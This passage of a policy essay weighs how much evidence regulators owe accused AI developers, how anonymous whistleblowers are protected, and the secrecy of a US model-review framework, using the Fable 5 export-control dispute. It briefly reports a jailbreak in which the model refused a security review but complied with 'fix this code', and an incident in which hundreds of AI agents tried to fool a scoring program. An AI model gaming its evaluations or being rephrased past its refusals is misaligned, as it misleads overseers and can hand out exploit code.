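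Storing old versions costs little by comparison. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk drive, though a copy that lets the developer resume training exactly needs several times as much. Security is a better reason not to keep old versions. A thief could use one, and it may still contain the fault that prompted the retraining. The flagged sessions also hold users' conversations, which the developer may have promised to delete. The developer could encrypt the weights and replace the conversations with invented test cases that raise the same problem.

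Neither audit law requires a developer to keep old weights. In Illinois the developer has to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years after that, and in California the auditor keeps the evidence for ten years. If a regulator orders retraining based on evidence the developer disputes, it should also order the developer to preserve the earlier version until the time for appeals has passed. Otherwise a developer that wins its appeal could have no earlier version to restore.

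### False reports and honest mistakes

Article 23(2) of the EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to punish people who knowingly report false information, and to let those they harm claim compensation under national law. Spain can fine an individual up to €300,000, while Germany's whistleblower law allows fines of up to €20,000, and only for knowingly making false information public. A person who lies to a German authority may still owe damages or face prosecution under other laws.

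An honest mistake doesn't count as a false report, and an employee who had reasonable grounds for her belief keeps the Directive's protection. The Illinois Act lets employees use the company's anonymous channel if they believe in good faith that something is wrong, but it protects them when they report to the state only if they have "reasonable cause". A sincere employee who relied on a rumour might meet the first test but not the second. The Act has no penalty for employees who lie, but knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime in the United States.

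An authority has to identify an anonymous source before it can punish her for lying, and a false report doesn't by itself show that she lied. Suppose an AI regulator receives 100 anonymous reports, of which 50 are true, 45 are honest mistakes and 5 are lies. If it identified everyone who sent a false report, it would expose 45 honest people to catch 5 liars. If news of this then discouraged one in five honest employees from reporting, the regulator would lose 10 of the next 50 true reports.

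American courts have faced a similar choice in libel cases against anonymous internet users. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councilman in Delaware wanted to know who had insulted him on a local website. The state's Supreme Court refused to reveal the author because the councilman hadn't first produced enough evidence to support his claim. It didn't expect him to prove malice at that stage, since he could hardly know the motives of someone he couldn't identify. Courts could reasonably hold a developer that wants an anonymous source identified to the same standard, by requiring it to show that the allegation was false and had caused it serious harm.

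An intermediary who knows each source's name could make it possible to punish sources who lie without exposing the others. She would tell each source at the start that she will release the name only if a judge finds strong evidence of a deliberate lie. Some honest people would not come forward, because they might not trust the judge or the intermediary. If no one knows the source's name, the authority can still limit the damage from a false report by withdrawing any measure that relied on it and giving no weight to further messages from the same inbox.

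A forged document is the clearest evidence that someone lied, but it may not show who. If the screenshot in the March memo showed 14 successes and the original logs showed 2, somebody must have changed the number, but the memo's author may have received the screenshot from a colleague and believed it.

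## How much disclosure is owed: the main positions

Under the standard from *Doe v. Cahill*, a developer would have to produce evidence that a report is false before learning who wrote it, but it may need to know the author to find that evidence. People disagree about who should bear the risk of a mistake.

They mostly agree that governments may restrict a dangerous model. Days before the Fable letter arrived, Amodei argued that governments should have the power to block models that outside assessors find too risky. He also wanted safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein notes. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by security researchers who had signed an open letter against the suspension, also accepts that countries may regulate their companies but calls for a more transparent process.

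### Seeing and questioning the grounds

On the strictest view, nobody should suffer a penalty on grounds they can't see and question. This view comes from criminal trials and from cases like William Greene's security clearance, so applying it to AI developers is a reconstruction. The best argument for it is that the accused often knows things no official would think to check. Anthropic, for example, could have told the Pentagon at once that it had no way to switch Claude off after delivery. Officials also have less reason to examine their evidence carefully if they never have to show it to an opponent.

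The closest argument about AI is a commentary by Kevin Frazier for the Cato Institute, written soon after the Fable letter. He judged the letter by four principles of the rule of law:

- **Publicity:** people know the rules that apply to them.
- **Prospectivity:** they know the rules early enough to follow them.
- **Legality:** officials act only where they have clear authority.
- **Generality:** officials treat like cases alike.

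Frazier thought the letter did badly on all four. The public learned of it from Anthropic, not from the government. Hardly anyone had expected officials to use export controls this way, and it was doubtful that the law covered AI models. Other companies also had models with advanced hacking abilities, so if the restriction was lawful and necessary, they should have received letters too. He objected to a few people making AI policy behind closed doors "in response to non-public reports".

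Frazier doesn't hold the strict view, since he accepts that governments often have to withhold information or delay announcing what they have done. His principles also concern rules more than evidence, and a developer can know every rule and still not know what it did wrong. But generality is hard to enforce without evidence, because a developer can't show that a competitor's model behaves the same way unless it knows what its own model did.

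The strict view would also prevent regulators from using some true reports, because disclosing certain allegations would reveal who made them. Whether that loss is justified depends on how well the substitutes for full disclosure work. Researchers could test this with mock cases that contain planted errors, giving some defendants the full evidence and others only a gist and a special advocate. If both groups found about as many errors, the case for the strict view would be much weaker.

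### Repeating the result

Software companies fix a security flaw no matter who reports it, because they can check that it exists. One position applies the same reasoning to AI governance, holding that the source of a result hardly matters if someone else can reproduce it. Repeating a test is in some ways better than cross-examining a witness, because it doesn't depend on how convincing the witness sounds and it lets the reporter stay anonymous. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks takes this approach.

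The Fable 5 dispute shows how much a description of the method can help. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi quotes Katie Moussouris's account of the Amazon paper. Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security problems, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris thought this should never have led to an export control, and thezvi concluded that there had been no jailbreak.

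Anthropic later described the same work as including code that exploited a vulnerability. The two descriptions may be compatible, because a script can test a fix by trying the attack the fix should stop. So people could agree on what the researchers did and still disagree about how dangerous it was.

Reproduction also requires access to the right system. Cen and colleagues point out that nearly identical development procedures can produce systems that behave differently, so a copy may not share the original's faults. No test can show whether a manager ordered staff to hide a result.

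### Keeping insiders willing to report

Whistleblower advocates such as AIWI and Sayidali et al. put the reporter's safety first. They campaign for secure channels and protection against retaliation, but not for a particular rule on disclosure to accused developers, so applying their argument to disclosure extends it beyond what they propose.

One argument for protecting anonymous sources is that some mistakes are easier to notice than others. A developer that is wrongly fined can sue and talk to the press. If an engineer decides not to report a fault, there is no case to review, and the public may learn of the fault only after it has hurt someone. A regulator that judged its procedures by the complaints it received would therefore hear far more about unfairness to developers than about reports that were never made.

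The position is most convincing when a report leads officials to records that prove the case on their own. When the allegation is about an unrecorded conversation, the advocates have to accept that either some guilty managers will escape or some innocent ones will face an accusation they can't properly answer.

### Official discretion in an emergency

In June 2026, the Trump administration argued that officials must be able to act quickly on evidence they trust. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the government issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw. Newswav's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* quotes him as finding it "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could call the jailbreak minor, given its own warnings about what Mythos could do.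 Officials also told Fox Business that they had lost trust in Anthropic because of its "recklessness". Several of the outlet's sources said the government had made clear beforehand that the release would be the first test of its new executive order on AI.

Officials also said they had tried persuasion first. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that this effort lasted nearly 24 hours. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that it got 90 minutes, unless the officials counted time they spent talking among themselves.

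The argument for discretion is strongest when an attack may already be under way. If a hostile group was using the jailbreak, a day's delay could have let it break into hospitals or power companies, and no later ruling would have undone that. Explaining the suspicion might also have revealed to the group how American intelligence had found it. But outsiders can't tell whether undisclosed evidence is strong or weak, and officials never showed publicly what the suspicion of Chinese use was based on.

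thezvi offers a compromise. He thinks the White House must be able to demand a model's withdrawal for a good reason, should get some deference when it claims an emergency, and must then let others check the claim. He even thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down, although he considered the evidence absurd.

Officials' reasons are easier to check when they write them down before acting. In September 2026 President Trump barred journalists from CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House, and government lawyers defended the ban on national-security grounds. The outlets' lawyer said that officials first mentioned national security days after imposing the ban, according to NPR's *Judge orders Trump administration to restore journalists' access to White House* (2026). Judge Timothy Kelly doubted that security was the real motive. In October he ruled for the outlets, relying repeatedly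 on Trump's complaints about their coverage, as NPR's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House* (2026) reports. The government is appealing. A judge reviewing an emergency AI order would face the same question of whether officials identified the stated danger before or after they decided to act.

Supporters of discretion should reconsider if later tests usually find that the grounds for emergency AI orders were weak, and critics should reconsider if the tests usually confirm those grounds. The Fable letter is only one case, and the two sides still disagree about what to conclude from it.

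### More disclosure for harsher measures

A fifth view, reconstructed here from *Mathews v. Eldridge* and the British control-order cases, is that more severe and permanent measures require more disclosure. A regulator could open an inquiry without telling the developer why. If it imposed a two-week restriction, it would have to give the developer the gist of the evidence within hours. For a large fine or a permanent ban, it would have to disclose the evidence itself and give the developer some way to question the source.

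This view partly meets the concern behind each of the others. Officials can act quickly at first, the source stays protected while little is at stake, and the developer sees the evidence before the damage becomes permanent. It also concentrates effort on the decisions that matter most, since a developer gains little from contesting a letter that leads only to a request for documents.

A source has to decide whether to report before anyone knows how far the case will go. An employee who is told she'll stay anonymous "unless we impose a serious penalty" may reasonably expect to be identified, because she is reporting something serious. An authority can avoid misleading her by promising permanent secrecy at the start and accepting that it may never be able to use her account to support a fine.

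Officials could also choose measures that look mild on paper. In late June 2026, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. There was no public order, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief by a non-profit group that had sued for records about the government's AI reviews. If a rule ties the amount of disclosure owed to the severity of an order, customers are owed none when there is no order. To cover such cases, the rule would have to consider how a measure affects people, whatever officials call it.

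### Does disclosure deter reporting?

In the earlier example, which used invented costs, a wrongful fine cost €45 million. If a defect was real, failing to restrict the model cost €60 million and failing to fine the developer cost €5 million. Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports, half of them true, and naming the sources would let developers prevent 15 wrongful fines, saving €675 million. Each truthful reporter who stays silent costs €65 million, because without her report the regulator neither restricts the model nor fines the developer. Naming sources then does more harm than good if it silences more than 10 of the 50 truthful reporters.

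Naming sources also becomes less valuable as other ways of exposing mistakes improve. If a gist and a neutral test had already exposed 12 of the 15 mistakes, naming the sources would prevent only the other three, saving €135 million. The loss from silencing three truthful reporters would outweigh that saving.

Nobody can estimate these figures for AI with much confidence. Six of the thirteen signatories of the 2024 open letter by AI lab employees withheld their names, which suggests that many insiders fear exposure, but we don't know how many of the six would have signed if they had to give their names. Company hotlines provide more data, but it is mostly about workplace conduct.

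There is some evidence about companies that share information. In July 2026 the government launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for working with companies to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Protect Democracy explains that the sharing relies on a 2015 law that protects participants from liability and disclosure. A senior official said that "this effort is fundamentally challenged" if the law expires. The official wanted Congress to renew it, so the warning is weak evidence on its own. The protections lapsed once before, for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and comparing how much companies shared before, during and after would be a much better test.

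Amazon told Fox Business that it doesn't share the details of its talks with governments about security risks. The press named Amazon within days anyway. This evidently didn't end the relationship, since Amazon went on to help Anthropic draft the severity scale. But an engineer has much less bargaining power than a major investor, so her advocates could fairly say that Amazon's experience has no bearing on hers.

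Those who favor limited disclosure should accept more of it if a country with strong remedies for retaliation began naming sources to the accused and the number of truthful reports didn't fall. Their opponents should accept less disclosure if reports dropped sharply after one well-known exposure of a source.

### Secret tests and the unpublished US framework

A separate reason for keeping tests secret is that developers could train their models to pass a test they had seen. The US government has gone further and kept its procedure for reviewing models secret.

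The June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models and a classified benchmark to decide which models need review. Under the framework, developers would give the government exclusive access to a model for up to 30 days, and selected "trusted partners" would then get it ahead of the public. On 3 August an official told reporters that the framework was finished but wouldn't say what it contained. Several large technology companies went to Washington the next day to look over the current draft, according to Forlini (2026) in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

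Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework from four agencies, and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". It argues that companies left out of the programme can't find out why, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, similarly calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

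The group asked only for the framework's text, its legal basis, the list of participants and the terms of participation, not for the classified benchmark. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, makes the same distinction in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. He accepts that officials may have good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". A coalition of 28 organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, told Trump much the same in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

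The White House has replied that national-security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. That is a good reason to black out passages about the tests, but a poor one to withhold a description of how a developer applies for review.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but on 30 October the government withheld every record it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of the 30 records, which total 60 pages. One is the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July. The government claims that releasing the withheld material could cause "grave damage to national security", although an official had implied in August that the framework wasn't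 classified. Another 28 are emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access. Officials say the names come from confidential customer lists. The last is a draft executive order, the only record the government identified on its legal authority.

The index works much like a gist because it lets the group dispute each refusal without reading the document. The judge can also read the documents in private. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told The Daily Signal that the agencies involved cannot claim executive privilege. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds by early November. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has seen it.

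Real cases support both keeping tests secret and disclosing them. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents tried to fool a scoring program they had inferred from a published paper. But only an audit of the source code exposed the flaw in the DNA program FST. Courts rarely order such access. Cen and colleagues examined 24 proceedings in which someone had sought the source code of TrueAllele, a similar program, and the courts refused to order disclosure in 21.

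Exam boards partly solve this by keeping this year's exam secret and publishing last year's. A government laboratory could do the same with AI tests and publish its error rates in the meantime. The retired tests would also help show whether secrecy is justified. If models did much better on published questions than on new ones of the same difficulty, that would support secrecy. If outside experts found that the answer key was wrong for a tenth of the retired questions, penalties based on the questions still hidden would be hard to defend.

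### Rivals and secret channels

A company can use a confidential channel to hurt a competitor, but its motive is hard to judge from outside, as Amazon's case shows. According to aicentral's *Investor and Informant*, Amazon has invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells competing models through its cloud service, and the export control affected none of those. Amazon therefore had a business reason to keep quiet as well as one to speak up. Nothing published so far shows that either influenced the report, and Anthropic agreed that the technique worked.

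Reproducing a result doesn't remove this risk. Suppose a company tries a jailbreak on ten models, including its own, and it works on all of them, but the company reports only the result for its closest competitor's model. The report is true and any laboratory can confirm it, but a regulator that acts on it will restrict only one of ten equally risky models. Running the same prompts on every comparable model, including the reporter's, would fix this and also satisfy Frazier's principle of generality.

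The regulator could also tell the accused developer that the report came from a competitor without saying which one. A large company seldom has as much to fear from exposure as an employee, so it has a weaker claim to complete secrecy. A small business that depends on the developer's model is closer to the employee's position, because the developer could cut off its access.

Secret rules can help established companies even if nobody files a false report. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the large companies have read the White House framework and open-source developers mostly haven't. A small laboratory that doesn't know the rules may spend months preparing for the wrong test. This is an argument from incentives, and ARI claims only that the framework "may" strengthen the largest companies. Records of which companies received early access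 and how long each review took would help settle whether it does, and Protect Democracy wants records of this kind.

### Should a large company get the protection owed to a person?

Courts developed the right to confront a witness mainly for people who might go to prison. A large AI developer risks losing a great deal of money but not its liberty, and its lawyers and engineers can reconstruct the case against it from a few details. These differences support giving it less protection than a criminal defendant.

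American courts nevertheless give companies a right to notice and a reply, as they did for Ralls, and Judge Kelly found that the government had violated the three news organisations' due-process rights. There is also a practical reason for giving companies these rights, because Legion LegalTech and Anthropic's foreign engineers lost access to Fable 5 without being accused of anything and had no better way to contest the evidence than through Anthropic. A manager accused in an anonymous memo is in an even worse position, because the developer may prefer to sacrifice him and settle.

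Cen and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that AI companies hold most of the evidence and the people they harm can't get it. They call this the "privatization of proof". A court asks an injured person to show why she needs the company's records, but she often can't show that without seeing them. Cen and colleagues list seven things that companies have and their opponents mostly lack: the model, the data, the internal documentation, the logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure.

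One of their examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to use a risk score from a proprietary program, COMPAS, when sentencing Eric Loomis. He could see the score and the answers that went into it, but not how the program combined them. The court considered this enough and required only that future reports carry a written warning about the program's limits. Loomis faced prison, yet he had less access to the evidence than an AI developer facing a fine in the EU, whose own experts can read the unredacted file.

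Even well-funded opponents struggle to search a company's data. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, the company gave the newspapers two virtual machines on which to search its training data. Partway through the search, the programs and results stored on one machine were deleted. The *Times* said it had spent more than 150 hours on the search and blamed OpenAI's engineers for the deletion, while OpenAI blamed how the newspapers had used the machine.

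Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so they don't conclude that companies must hand over everything. A company that won't release its source code could allow supervised tests of the program, or supply its internal test results and a representative sample of its logs. The court would ask what the other side needs to prove, then look for the least sensitive form of access that would let them prove it.

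The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants to see an anonymous report, since it can often check the allegation against its own records without knowing who wrote the report. A regulator could also require disclosure from the developer in return, giving it a fuller gist only after it has preserved and handed over the logs that could prove the report right. A developer that refused would be asking to examine the regulator's evidence while withholding its own, and a developer with a good answer to the allegation would lose little by agreeing.
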